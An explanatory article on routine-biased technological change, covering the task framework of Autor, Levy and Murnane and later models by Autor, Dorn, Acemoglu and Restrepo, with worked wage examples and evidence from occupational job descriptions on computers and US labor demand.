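# Routine-Biased Technological Change: Computers, Job Tasks and the US Labor Market

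## Tasks, skills and the puzzle the theory was built to solve

Routine-biased technological change is the theory in labor economics that computers replace people in tasks that follow explicit rules, such as keeping accounts or sorting parts, and raise the value of people who solve problems, manage others or persuade them. Physical work that is hard to write rules for, such as cleaning a building, changes much less. David Autor and Frank Levy of MIT and Richard Murnane of Harvard first set out the theory in full in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). Economists have since used it to explain why middle-paid jobs in the United States and elsewhere declined relative to both high-paid and low-paid jobs.

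The theory of routine-biased technological change grew out of dissatisfaction with an older one, skill-biased technological change, which holds that new technology raises demand for more educated workers relative to less educated ones. This was the usual explanation for why the wages of American college graduates rose relative to everyone else's from about 1980, as computers spread through offices and factories. It is simple and fits a surprising amount of history.

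### The race between education and technology

The standard model of skill-biased change sorts the workforce into two groups. College graduates, plus half of the people with some college, count as skilled. People with no more than a high school education, plus the other half of those with some college, count as unskilled. The groups do different work, and an employer can swap one for the other only imperfectly. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easy the swap is: the higher it is, the less relative wages have to move when the mix of workers changes. If employers pay each group what its last worker adds to output, the wage gap follows from a single equation, given here as Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020), in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, write it:

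$$\ln(w_S / w_U) = (1/\sigma)\,[D - \ln(L_S / L_U)]$$

The left side is the college wage premium, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of skilled to unskilled wages. On the right, *D* is the relative demand for graduates, which skill-biased technology raises, and the last term is their relative supply. In the 1970s, the economist Jan Tinbergen described demand and supply as running a race. The premium rises when demand grows faster than supply and falls when supply grows faster.

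Autor, Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz fitted this equation to US data from 1914 to 2017. They estimated σ at about 1.62, which means that a 10 percent rise in the relative supply of graduates lowers the premium by about 6 percent. Between 1939 and 1979 relative supply grew by 3.1 percent a year and the premium drifted down. Between 1979 and 2017 supply growth fell to 2.1 percent a year, and the premium roughly doubled, from 49 to 96 percent. The equation implies that demand grew by about 2.7 percent a year before 1979 and 3.3 percent after. The slowdown in supply accounts for 62 percent of the turn from a falling premium to a rising one.

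That is a good record for such a small model. The model also partly explains inequality in general. The same economists calculate that rising returns to college account for 75 percent of the growth in the variance of hourly wages between 1980 and 2000. After 2000 the figure drops to 38 percent, because most of the new inequality arose among graduates, and a model with one skilled group cannot explain differences within that group. More recently, the model has also begun to overpredict the college premium, which has been flat since 2015, as Katz (2025) shows in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*. McKay (2025), in *What happened to the college wage premium?*, attributes the stall to slower growth in demand for graduates.

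### What the two-group model leaves out

Researchers cannot observe *D* directly. They infer it, usually as a smooth trend that captures whatever supply does not explain, and attribute that trend to technology. But the trend could also reflect other changes. Unions weakened after 1980 and the minimum wage lost purchasing power, and either change would widen the pay gap between graduates and others. Autor and colleagues concede this in their 2020 paper but still give technology the main role, because graduates made up a growing share of workers within individual firms and industries even as they became more expensive to employ. That is hard to explain unless something had made graduates more useful.

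In their estimates, demand for graduates grows more slowly from the early 1990s. Yet *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor 2014) reports that computers and software rose most as a share of business investment during the 1990s. If the trend measures the effect of computers, demand should have grown faster in that decade. The 2020 paper calls the slowdown puzzling and allows that two groups of workers may be too few to show the effect of computers.

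Autor and colleagues had raised a more basic objection in 2003. By then, many studies had shown that industries, firms and plants that adopted computers also employed more graduates. Calling this skill bias, they wrote, "merely labels the correlation without explaining its cause." An explanation would have to start from what computers do at work, or what people do with them, and show why that makes educated workers more valuable. The two-group model cannot provide one because it represents technology only as a number that rises.

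The model also has trouble explaining how employment changed across education levels. Because it has only two groups, a shift in demand can favor the more educated or the less educated, but no value of *D* makes both grow at the expense of a middle group. This became a serious problem once economists noticed that employment was growing at both ends. Maarten Goos and Alan Manning found the pattern in Britain and, as BBVA OpenMind recounts, coined the term "job polarization" for it in 2007. Adding a third group with a middling education would only describe the problem. If technology favors education, people in the middle should do better than people below them, and the theory gives no reason why they would do worse.

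The 2003 paper took aim at the missing cause and hardly touched the missing middle. Its answer turned out to help with both.

### From workers to tasks

Autor, Levy and Murnane proposed looking at work from what they called a "machine's-eye" view, in which a job is a bundle of tasks such as moving an object, performing a calculation, passing on information or resolving a discrepancy. A task is a unit of work activity that produces output. A skill is a worker's capacity to perform tasks, which economists often approximate by years of schooling. The older model did not distinguish between tasks and skills, since it treated a graduate and graduate-level work as the same thing. Separating them lets economists ask whether a machine could do each task, and then work out what happens to the people whose skills suit the tasks that remain.

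To explain what a computer could do, the paper goes back to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following instructions on punched cards. One surviving program uses more than 10,000 cards to weave a silk portrait of Jacquard. Like the loom, modern computers carry out stored instructions quickly and accurately, and they work on symbols, which are binary numbers instead of holes in a card. The main change has been the price. Autor cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the real cost of a standard set of computations has fallen at least 1.7 trillion-fold since people did them by hand, with most of the fall coming after 1980.

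In this literature, a task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. It is nonroutine if people do not understand the rules well enough to write them in code. A routine task in this sense need not be dull, frequent or easy. Multiplying large numbers is routine, for example, although most people find it hard. Nonroutine tasks, such as tidying a closet, can be poorly paid.

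The second distinction is between cognitive (mental) tasks and manual (physical) tasks. Combining the two distinctions gives four categories of task, each with its own prediction about the effect of computers.

| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| **Mental** | Bank teller serving customers with repetitive requests: computers replace much of the labor | Lawyer drafting a legal argument: computers make the worker more productive |
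| **Physical** | Assembly worker repeating one operation: machines replace much of the labor | Janitor cleaning a building: computers have little effect either way |

Machines had been replacing repetitive physical labor since the Industrial Revolution, so the prediction that computers would replace assembly workers only extended an old trend. The prediction that they would replace bank tellers was newer, since earlier business technology had increased the demand for clerical work. In the nineteenth century, larger enterprises produced more records and only people could process them, which created a huge demand for clerks. Computers also produce more information, but they can also process it.

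The lawyer gains for a different reason. Cheap routine work is an input to nonroutine work. For example, a fast and complete search of past cases improves legal research, and up-to-date market figures improve a manager's decisions. When a computer looks up the information, the lawyer's or manager's judgment in using it becomes more valuable.

Real jobs rarely consist of tasks from only one cell. Cash machines took over many of a bank teller's functions, though they could not verify a signature or chat while counting out the money. The theory therefore holds even if a machine cannot do everything a teller does, as long as the routine and nonroutine parts of a job are imperfect substitutes, so that a fall in the price of one does not eliminate demand for the other.

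### Why bookkeeping was routine and driving was not

Bookkeeping is easier to computerize than driving, even though people find it harder. It takes training, and it paid a respectable wage for most of the twentieth century, while most adults learn to drive. The two-group model, which focuses on education, would also rank bookkeeping above driving. The task approach reverses that order because a bookkeeper's core work is recording, calculating and checking by fixed procedures, and a programmer who knows the procedures can write them out in full. Autor describes this as a kind of simulation, in which a computer that runs a company's payroll goes through nearly the same steps as the clerks who once did it.

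That method does not work for driving through city traffic. The driver has to pick out a cyclist against a cluttered background, guess what a pedestrian is about to do and adjust the steering by feel, and no driver can state the rules for doing these things. Another example from the 2003 paper is reading scrawled handwriting on a check, which people do at a glance but cannot explain.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi had made the general point in 1966: "We can know more than we can tell." He observed, for example, that studying the theory of the motorcar does not replace a driver's skill. Such knowledge is tacit. A programmer must understand every step of a task before writing the program, so a programmed machine cannot perform a task that people do without knowing the steps, however cheap computing becomes. Autor later named this difficulty Polanyi's paradox.

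Autor lists developing a hypothesis and organizing a closet among the tasks that resisted programming. Highly paid professionals do the first and some of the lowest-paid workers in the economy do the second, but both tasks depend on judgment and common sense that nobody has managed to spell out. Bookkeeping, filing and repetitive assembly lie between them in pay. The theory therefore offers an explanation for the missing middle, because if computers take over what people can codify, and codifiable work is concentrated in middle-paid jobs, the losses will occur there.

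There were ways around Polanyi's paradox even in 2003. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, had noted in 1960 that controlling the environment can substitute for flexibility. Fitting a windshield takes a good eye and a steady hand if the car may be anywhere, but a machine can do it without sight on an assembly line that delivers each car to the same spot. Which tasks are routine therefore depends on how people arrange the workplace as well as on software, and it changes over time. The 2003 paper described creative and problem-solving tasks as not "(yet)" lending themselves to computers, and a footnote set aside neural networks, which were still under development and had played little part in the computer revolution so far. Polanyi's paradox constrains machines that need explicit instructions, and machine learning weakens that constraint by inferring rules from examples.

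### Five categories, three categories and a name

If a task counts as routine because a computer can do it, then the claim that computers replace people in routine tasks is true by definition. To test the claim, Autor and colleagues needed a measure of tasks that did not depend on where computers were already in use. They took it from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a US Department of Labor handbook first published in 1939 to help public employment offices match people to jobs. Its examiners visited workplaces and rated thousands of occupations on 44 scales.

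The 2003 paper used five of these scales, one for each category of task. It split nonroutine mental work into analytic tasks, measured by the mathematics a job requires, and interactive tasks, measured by responsibility for directing, controlling and planning. It measured routine mental work by the need to meet precise limits, tolerances or standards. For routine physical work it used finger dexterity, which is needed for tasks such as packing eggs and attaching the hands to watches. For nonroutine physical work it used coordination of eye, hand and foot, which is needed for activities ranging from tending cattle and driving a bus to gymnastics. These measures are only proxies. Surgery, for example, also requires finger dexterity, but that does not make it programmable.

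Later studies mostly reduced the five to three. Analytic and interactive tasks became *abstract* tasks. Routine mental and routine physical tasks became *routine* tasks, since computers replace labor in both. Nonroutine physical work and in-person work, such as caring for someone, kept the name *manual*. The label "manual" causes confusion because repetitive assembly is manual labor in ordinary English but routine in the three-way grouping.

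The formal model of 2003 largely left out nonroutine physical work, since computers seemed neither to replace it nor to help it much. In *The Polarization of the U.S. Labor Market*, Autor, Katz and Kearney (2006) included this work and matched the three groups of tasks to pay levels: abstract tasks to high-wage jobs, routine tasks to many traditional middle-wage jobs, and manual tasks to low-wage jobs. The regrouping gave the theory three groups instead of two and a reason for the middle one to shrink, so it could address growth at both ends of the wage scale.

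For some years economists called this the routinization hypothesis. *Explaining job polarization* (Goos, Manning and Salomons, 2014), a study of 16 Western European countries, uses the present name in its subtitle, which lists "routine-biased technological change" and offshoring, the movement of work abroad, as possible causes. The term is modeled on "skill-biased" technological change, which favors skill, but here the bias is against labor in routine tasks.

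## Theory: how cheaper computers change the demand for tasks

Classifying tasks as routine or nonroutine shows where computers can replace people, but not how pay changes as a result. A bookkeeper whose tasks can be done by a computer may become a manager or a cleaner, or may keep the same job for less money. The outcome depends on the price of computers, what other work the bookkeeper can do, and what customers buy once goods get cheaper. Economists have studied these effects with three main models, each adding something the previous one left out.

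### Computers that compete with clerks

The 2003 paper by Autor and colleagues contains a small formal model. An economy makes one product from two inputs, routine tasks and nonroutine tasks:

$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-b} \, L_N^{\,b}$$

*Q* is output, which sells at a price of 1. $L_R$ is routine labor and $L_N$ is nonroutine labor, which here includes only analytic and interactive work. *C* is computer capital, measured in units that each do as much routine work as one unit of labor. The exponent *b*, between 0 and 1, is the share of income that goes to nonroutine work. The price of computer capital, *p*, falls over time for reasons outside the model, and this decline is the only source of change in the model.

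The plus sign makes computers and routine workers perfect substitutes, so an employer who needs ten units of routine work can get them from computers, workers or any mix of the two. The exponents make routine and nonroutine work imperfect substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. They also make each kind of work more productive when there is more of the other.

The routine wage, $w_R$, follows from the plus sign. Employers would use only computers for routine tasks if labor cost more than *p*, and only labor if it cost less, so when they use both, $w_R = p$. A clerk's pay per unit of work therefore falls one for one with the price of computing. The paper adds that *p* was probably above the routine wage before the computer era, so a fall in the price had no effect on wages until computers became cheap enough to compete.

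To find the nonroutine wage, $w_N$, let *θ* be the amount of routine work, by people and machines together, for each unit of nonroutine work: $θ = (L_R + C)/L_N$. Employers pay each kind of labor what its last unit adds to output, which gives

$$w_R = (1-b)\,θ^{-b} \qquad \text{and} \qquad w_N = b\,θ^{\,1-b}$$

When *p* falls, $w_R$ must fall with it, and the left-hand equation shows that this can happen only if *θ* rises. Employers buy computers until *θ* has risen enough. By the right-hand equation, a higher *θ* also raises the nonroutine wage.

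Suppose *b* is 0.5 and a unit of computer capital costs 0.50. The routine wage is then 0.50, which requires *θ* to equal 1, and the nonroutine wage is also 0.50. Now let the price fall to 0.25. The routine wage halves to 0.25, *θ* rises to 4, and the nonroutine wage doubles to 1.00, so the ratio of nonroutine to routine pay rises from 1 to 4. In general, a 1 percent fall in the computer price raises this ratio by 1/*b* percent, or 2 percent here.

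These wages are per unit of work, and people differ in how many units they can do. In the model, each worker can supply either *r* units of routine work or *n* units of nonroutine work, and chooses whichever pays more. The choice depends on comparative advantage, meaning how good a worker is at one kind of work relative to the other, rather than on how good they are at either. A worker chooses nonroutine work if *n*/*r* is at least $w_R/w_N$. In the example, that threshold drops from 1 to 0.25, so someone who is only a third as productive at nonroutine work as at routine work now earns more by switching.

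Three workers who are equally good at routine work can fare very differently when the computer price halves:

| Routine ability (*r*) | Nonroutine ability (*n*) | Earnings at *p* = 0.50 | Earnings at *p* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.40, routine | 0.20, routine |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40, routine | 0.40, nonroutine |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.40, routine | 0.70, nonroutine |

All three workers do routine work at first. Afterwards, one stays and earns half as much as before, while the other two switch tasks, one earning the same as before and the other earning more. If workers could not change tasks, a higher *θ* would affect wages per unit in the same way, but no one could avoid the fall in routine pay.

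In the example, *θ* quadruples after the price of computers falls, so the economy uses more routine work even though fewer people do it. Computers supply the whole increase and also replace the people who left. Clerical employment can therefore fall while clerical output grows greatly.

Because computing has a single national price, economists can observe only one history of its decline. Autor and colleagues therefore extended the model to many industries, which all face the same price *p* but differ in *b*. Industries with a low *b* spend more on routine work. The model predicts that as the price falls, they will buy more computers, cut more routine labor and add more nonroutine labor than industries with a high *b*. The same should hold for occupations. The 2003 paper tested these predictions with job descriptions.

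The prediction about nonroutine labor also depends on the paper's assumption that demand for each industry's product is elastic, meaning that a 1 percent price cut raises sales by more than 1 percent. Cheaper computing lowers costs most in routine-heavy industries. If the elasticity is 2 and the nonroutine wage does not change, a 1 percent fall in the computer price raises an industry's demand for nonroutine labor by 1 − *b* percent, which is 0.7 percent if *b* is 0.3 and 0.2 percent if *b* is 0.8. If product demand were inelastic, demand for nonroutine labor would fall, because sales would rise only slightly and each unit of output would take less nonroutine labor.

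### Where displaced workers go

Because the 2003 model omits manual work, everyone who leaves routine work moves to analytic or interactive work, which is a cheerful prospect but does not match the growth of low-paid jobs. David Autor and the economist David Dorn (2013), in *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs...*, added the missing destination. Their economy produces goods and in-person services. Services need only manual labor, so their output equals the amount of manual labor in them, and computers do not help. The output of goods, *G*, is

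$$G = L_A^{\,1-b} \, X^{\,b}, \qquad X = (L_R^{\,m} + C^{\,m})^{1/m}$$

$L_A$ is abstract labor, which only highly educated workers supply, and *X* is total routine input from people and computers. Here *b* is the weight of *routine* tasks, whereas in the 2003 model it was the weight of nonroutine tasks. The new parameter *m*, between 0 and 1, determines how easily computers replace routine labor. The elasticity of substitution between the two is 1/(1 − *m*), so an *m* of 0.5 gives an elasticity of 2. As *m* approaches 1, they become perfect substitutes, as in the 2003 model.

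Less educated workers choose between routine work producing goods and manual work providing services. They are all equally good at manual work but differ in their ability at routine work, so the least able at routine work are the first to leave it. Consumers buy both goods and services, and *s* is the elasticity of substitution between them. When *s* is low, cheap goods are a poor replacement for services, so a household that saves money on a television still wants haircuts.

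Computers now have two opposing effects on a routine worker. They compete with the worker, but they also increase the output of goods, and that can make the remaining routine labor more productive. Autor and Dorn study what happens as the computer price falls toward zero and computers come to supply nearly all routine input. In that limit, less educated workers end up in services if

$$\frac{1}{s} > \frac{b-m}{b}$$

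The condition follows from comparing the growth rates of routine and service pay. If total routine input *X* rises by 1 percent while everybody stays in the same job, output of goods rises by *b* percent. Differentiating the production function shows that the pay for a unit of routine labor, measured in goods, changes by *b* − *m* percent, where *b* reflects the growth in output and *m* reflects competition from computers. Service workers produce no more than before, but goods have become more plentiful, so the price of a service in terms of goods rises by *b*/*s* percent. The rise is larger when consumers are less willing to swap services for goods. Service pay therefore grows faster than routine pay when *b*/*s* is greater than *b* − *m*. Dividing both sides by *b* gives the condition.

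William Baumol described a related mechanism in the 1960s, when he explained why live performance becomes more expensive as manufacturing improves. A string quartet needs as many players as ever, and their pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere. The difference here is that computers raise productivity in goods production by doing the work of one group of workers, which pushes them toward services.

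Two sets of values show that the outcome can go either way. Each pay figure is the percentage change in pay, measured in goods, for a 1 percent rise in routine input, before anyone changes jobs.

| | *b* = 0.6, *m* = 0.5, *s* = 1 | *b* = 0.9, *m* = 0.1, *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/*s* | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| (*b* − *m*)/*b* | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| Condition | met | not met |
| Abstract pay (*b*) | +0.60 | +0.90 |
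| Routine pay (*b* − *m*) | +0.10 | +0.80 |
| Service pay (*b*/*s*) | +0.60 | +0.45 |
| Where less educated workers end up | services | goods production |

In the left-hand column, computers compete strongly with routine workers and consumers do not readily give up services for goods, so routine pay lags and workers move into services. In the right-hand column, computers are poor substitutes for routine labor, which gains from the growth in output almost as much as abstract labor does. Consumers also switch easily to goods, so employment in services shrinks. The theory therefore allows cheaper computers to draw people *into* routine jobs. Ruling that out requires facts about technology and tastes that cannot be deduced from what a computer can do. The outcome is impossible in the 2003 model because computers and routine labor are perfect substitutes there (*m* = 1), which means the right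 side of the condition is never positive.

Autor and Dorn's condition for wage polarization is stricter than the condition for growth in service employment, since it also requires *s* to be at most 1. Abstract pay grows by *b* percent and service pay by *b*/*s* percent, so the two keep pace if *s* equals 1, and service workers catch up if *s* is below 1. If *s* is above 1, abstract workers pull away without limit. For example, if *b* = 0.6, *m* = 0.5 and *s* = 1.5, service pay rises by 0.4 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for routine pay and 0.6 percent for abstract pay. Workers still move into services, and the bottom still gains on the middle, but Autor and Dorn do not count this as wage polarization because the gap between the bottom and the top keeps widening.

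Employment polarization is therefore a safer prediction than wage polarization. The number of cleaners and carers in a country could grow without their pay keeping up with that of professionals, which would not contradict the theory but would suggest that consumers substitute fairly easily between goods and services. Autor and Dorn's result also describes only where the economy ends up, so the theory does not predict polarization in every decade. They tested the model using local labor markets, which differ in their share of routine work.

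### When machines take the middle of the range

Workers in the 2003 model choose freely between the two kinds of task, but in the goods-and-services model a less educated worker can never do abstract work. Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Autor relaxed this restriction in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (2011). Their model has three groups of workers, with low, middle and high skills, and a continuous range of tasks numbered from 0 to 1 in order of complexity. Workers in any group can do any task, and the market determines which tasks each group does.

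Employers assign tasks to workers by comparative advantage. High-skilled workers may be better at every task, but their lead is greatest in complex ones. Suppose a high-skilled worker is three times as fast as a middle-skilled worker at complex tasks and 1.2 times as fast at simple ones, and earns twice as much an hour. A complex task then costs a third less when the high-skilled worker does it, and a simple task costs two-thirds more. Employers will therefore give the complex task to the high-skilled worker and the simple task to the middle-skilled worker, even though the high-skilled worker is faster at both. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025), a review of this family of models, traces their structure back to theories of international trade, in which countries correspond to groups of workers and goods to tasks.

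The result is two borders. Low-skilled workers do every task below the border $I_L$, middle-skilled workers do the tasks from $I_L$ to $I_H$, and high-skilled workers do the rest. At each border an employer would pay the same for the task whichever neighboring group did it. The model also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, which means that the economy spends equally on all of them. A group that performs a third of the tasks therefore earns a third of total income. If *M* and *H* are the numbers of middle- and high-skilled workers, their relative wage is

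$$\frac{w_M}{w_H} = \frac{I_H - I_L}{1 - I_H} \times \frac{H}{M}$$

A group's relative pay rises when it performs a wider range of tasks and falls when more members share the income. The two-group model of supply and demand has the same supply effect, but in the task model technology can also move the borders between groups' ranges or remove part of a range.

Acemoglu and Autor use the model to study machines that take over a range of tasks in the middle. Suppose the three groups are equal in number and each performs a third of the tasks, and machines take over half of the middle group's tasks. If the borders between the groups' tasks didn't move, the middle group's share of the tasks would drop from 33 to 17 percent, and its pay would halve relative to that of both other groups. But middle-skilled workers are now cheaper to hire, so employers begin to give them tasks just beyond the old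 borders. If they gain 3 percent of all tasks from each of the other groups, their share recovers to about 23 percent and the others' shares shrink to about 30 percent each. Middle-skilled pay is then about three-quarters of the others' pay instead of half.

In the model, middle-skilled workers' wages fall relative to those of both low- and high-skilled workers, so wage polarization follows without any assumption about how consumers choose between services such as haircuts and goods such as televisions. But displaced middle-skilled workers also compete for low- and high-skilled tasks, which puts pressure on pay there too. Whether low-skilled workers fall further behind high-skilled ones depends on which tasks the displaced workers can take up more easily. A former payroll clerk can probably learn to stock shelves sooner than to practice law. If that is typical, displaced workers will crowd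 into low-skilled tasks and hold down pay there, and high-skilled workers' wages will rise relative to those of both other groups.

Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo call these knock-on changes ripple effects. They use them to explain why a machine and a worker, or two workers from different groups, are perfect substitutes in any single task but imperfect substitutes across the whole economy. Each specializes in different tasks, so they compete directly only for the borderline tasks that either could do. How much one group's losses hurt another therefore depends on how many of these tasks both groups could do.

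In standard models of skill-biased technological change, technology makes skilled workers more productive and always raises the real wages of unskilled workers, even as it widens the gap between them. In the assignment model, a machine that takes over a group's tasks can lower that group's real wages. Foreign workers who took over the same tasks would have the same effect on wages at home, so a decline in middle-skill jobs does not prove that automation caused it.

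### Displacement, productivity and reinstatement

Whether automation lowers real wages depends on the balance between forces that Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, have named and measured in a series of papers. The *displacement effect* is the loss of tasks to machines, which reduces demand for the workers who did them. The *productivity effect* increases demand for workers, because producing a task more cheaply makes the economy richer and some of the extra income pays for tasks that people still do.

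Autor (2026), in *Skills, Tasks, and Technologies (Part 2)*, a set of lecture slides, presents the equation from the two economists' 2022 work. Leaving ripple effects aside, the wage *w* of a group of workers changes by

$$\Delta \ln w = \frac{1}{λ}\,(\Delta \ln Y - d)$$

*Y* is the economy's output, *d* is the share of the group's tasks that machines take over, and *λ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The group gains only if the percentage growth in output is larger than the percentage of its tasks that it loses.

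For example, suppose two groups of workers and the owners of capital each receive a third of income, and *λ* is 1. Machines take over 3 percent of the first group's tasks, or 1 percent of all tasks in the economy, and do them 30 percent more cheaply. Productivity rises by only 0.3 percent, the product of 1 percent and 30 percent. Output rises by about 1.95 percent, mostly because the economy has added machines. The displaced group's wage falls by about 1.05 percent, the other group's wage rises by 1.95 percent, and the average wage rises by 0.45 percent. The machines would have to cut the cost of the tasks they take over by roughly 60 percent to keep the displaced group's wage from falling.

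Automation hurts workers most when it is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces, because it displaces as many people as a much cheaper machine would but creates little extra income to spend on other work they could do. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate the productivity gain in the United States between 1980 and 2016 by multiplying the value of the displaced tasks, about 10 percent of output, by the average cost saving of 30 percent. The gain is about 3 percent over the entire period. Displaced workers also compete for other workers' tasks, which spreads the losses. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's simulation, automation would have narrowed the pay gap between men and women by 6 percent through displacement alone, because men lost more tasks, but the narrowing falls to 2 percent once displaced men compete for tasks that women used to do.

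Displacement alone would shrink the range of human tasks with every generation of machines. The *reinstatement effect* counteracts this by creating new tasks in which people have a comparative advantage over machines. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), this effect always raises both the demand for labor and labor's share of national income. Using US industry data, the two economists attribute the slower growth of employment over the preceding three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. They inferred this by decomposing industry totals, without counting the tasks that disappeared or the new ones that appeared, which is why later research on new job titles matters so much to this part of the theory.

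New tasks are not the same as better tools, although people often describe both as technology that "augments" workers. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a better drill, which makes a worker more productive at drilling and at nothing else. If customers want only a certain number of holes, the better drill reduces the hours of drilling they will pay for. In the model, when *λ* is 0.5, a 10 percent gain in a group's productivity at its existing tasks lowers its wage by 10 percent, before counting any rise in total output. With *λ* above 1 the same gain would raise the wage. The effects of different technologies in their framework can be set side by side:

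| Technology | Example | Wages of the workers it affects | Labor's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Robots that take over welding | Can fall | Always falls |
| New tasks for people | Technical work that new machinery makes possible | Rise | Rises |
| Better tools for existing tasks | A better drill | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall |
| Better machines for tasks already automated | New inventory software that replaces old software | Rise | Small change either way |

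The last row shows why an economy can spend heavily on computers without displacing workers. Once software tracks the inventory, better software makes goods cheaper but takes no more tasks from people. The falling price of computing, the only force in the 2003 model, therefore combines two developments that affect workers differently: machines get better at the tasks they already do, and they take on new tasks.

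### What the models take as given

None of these models derives the boundary of routine work. The 2003 paper assumes that computers replace labor more easily in routine than in nonroutine tasks, but its equation would work equally well if $L_R$ stood for some other kind of work. Autor and colleagues based the assumption on what computers could do at the time. They quoted the computer scientist Patrick Winston, who had written in 1999 that language programs were "derailed by idioms, metaphors, convoluted syntax, or ungrammatical expressions." Language models no longer have that trouble. One can move tasks from one input to the other and solve the model again, but the forecasts about particular occupations no longer hold. The assignment model is more flexible, because machines can take any part of the range of tasks. Its prediction about the middle follows from the researchers' decision to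 put the machines there.

The 2003 and 2013 models also take technological change as given. The price of computers falls whatever happens to wages, and no firm decides what to invent. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, begin with a model of this kind, in which automation reduces employment and labor's share of income and may reduce wages. In their full model, researchers choose between automating old tasks and creating new ones, depending on which is more profitable. Automation makes labor cheaper, which makes further automation less profitable and creating new tasks for people more profitable. This can stabilize labor's share in the long run, but if capital is cheap enough relative to labor, the model's economy eventually automates every task.

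Finally, the 2003 model assumes that wages adjust until everyone has work. Each person supplies one unit of labor whatever the wage, and a clerk whose pay drops below what a nonroutine job offers takes that job at once, with no retraining and no search. Falling demand therefore lowers pay or moves workers to other tasks, but never causes unemployment. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, point out that most current frameworks still compare the economy before a technological shock with the economy after it has fully adjusted. During the adjustment, wages may be slow to change. Displaced workers may spend months without a job or lack the skills that vacancies require, and some, such as a 50-year-old bookkeeper, may never adjust.

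In these models, a task's value also depends more on how much of it the economy needs than on how many people could do it. Autor and Neil Thompson later built a model that focuses on how many people could do a task. In their model, automation can lower an occupation's pay by removing its expert tasks or raise it by removing its simple ones.

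## Evidence from job descriptions, surveys and job advertisements

Testing the 2003 model's predictions about routine-heavy industries requires a record of what people did at work in each industry, starting before computers spread. Figures on pay and schooling don't provide this. The United States had no survey designed for that purpose, so Autor and colleagues attached scores from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* to census records.

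### From job descriptions to centiles

The *Dictionary* covers more than 12,000 occupations, whereas the census sorts workers into about 450. To link the two, the economists used a 1971 survey file in which experts had matched each of 60,441 workers to an occupation in the *Dictionary*. They averaged these workers' scores to give every census occupation a score on each of the five scales, with separate averages for men and women, who often held different detailed jobs within the same census occupation. They then assigned the scores to employed people aged 18 to 64 in the censuses of 1960 to 1990 and in the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, for 1980, 1990 and 1998. The task content of each of the 140 industries is the average score of its workers, weighted by hours worked.

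The raw scores have no natural unit, so a job that scores 4 for mathematics requires more of it than a job that scores 2, but not necessarily twice as much. The economists therefore split the 1960 workforce into 1,120 groups by industry, sex and education, ranked the groups on each scale and expressed the ranks as centiles, which makes the 1960 average 50 on every scale. An average of 60 in a later year means that people have moved toward jobs that ranked higher on that scale in 1960.

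An insurer can change the tasks of its staff by replacing filing clerks with claims managers, or by keeping the clerks and giving them different work. To measure shifts among occupations, the economists held each occupation's scores at their 1977 level and tracked changes in employment from 1960 to 1998. To measure change within occupations, they compared the 1977 edition of the *Dictionary* with the 1991 revision. The national trends below reflect only shifts among occupations.

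| Task measure (centiles of 1960) | 1970 | 1998 | Change, everyone | Change, women | Change, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic | 51.9 | 58.7 | +6.8 | +16.2 | +2.9 |
| Interactive | 50.7 | 62.2 | +11.5 | +31.8 | +3.1 |
| Routine mental | 53.1 | 44.4 | −8.7 | −16.6 | −4.2 |
| Routine physical | 53.5 | 49.2 | −4.3 | −14.0 | −3.2 |
| Nonroutine physical | 46.2 | 41.3 | −4.9 | −4.2 | −0.6 |

Both routine measures rose during the 1960s. Routine mental work began to fall in the 1970s and routine physical work in the 1980s, which fits the timing of computers' spread. Nonroutine physical work fell in every decade, and fastest in the 1960s. Under the theory, computers should not affect this work, so its decline is not evidence for or against the theory. The measure of nonroutine physical work is based on coordination of eye, hand and foot, so its decline does not show whether low-paid service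 jobs were growing.

The changes are several times larger for women than for men. Women were entering the workforce in large numbers in these decades and staying in it longer, for reasons that had little to do with computers. Autor and colleagues reply that a change in demand would show up sooner among new entrants than among people who already had careers, and they report similar results when they analyze men and women separately. However, among women alone, the link between computers and interactive tasks, where women's work changed most, is positive but not statistically significant.

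### Which industries bought computers, and what followed

If the model is right, industries with more routine work in 1960 should have computerized more in later years. Autor and colleagues calculated each industry's routine share by dividing the sum of its two routine scores by the sum of all five scores. The average share was 40 percent, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Because hardly anyone used a computer at work in 1960, they treated each industry's computer use in 1997 as a measure of its adoption since 1960, and ranked the industries by it.

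Each extra percentage point of routine share in 1960 was associated with a rank 1.85 centiles higher in 1997, with a standard error of 0.48. Two industries 10 points apart in 1960 would be about 19 centiles apart in 1997, or roughly 13 percentage points apart in the share of workers using a computer. This is good evidence on the direction of the effect, because computers that an industry bought in the 1980s cannot have determined whom it employed in 1960. However, the occupations' scores date from 1977, so only the mix of occupations predates the computer era. The routine share also accounts for only 10 percent of the variation in the ranking.

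If Americans had bought fewer manufactured goods and more health care, the national mix of tasks would have changed even without computers, so it matters whether tasks also changed within industries. In the 1960s, growth in analytic work came mostly from the expansion of industries that already used a lot of it. After that, most of the change in tasks occurred within industries. Interactive work grew by 5.3 centiles in the 1980s, of which 4.8 came from within industries. Routine mental work fell at a rate of 4.9 centiles a decade between 1990 and 1998, of which 3.6 came from within industries.

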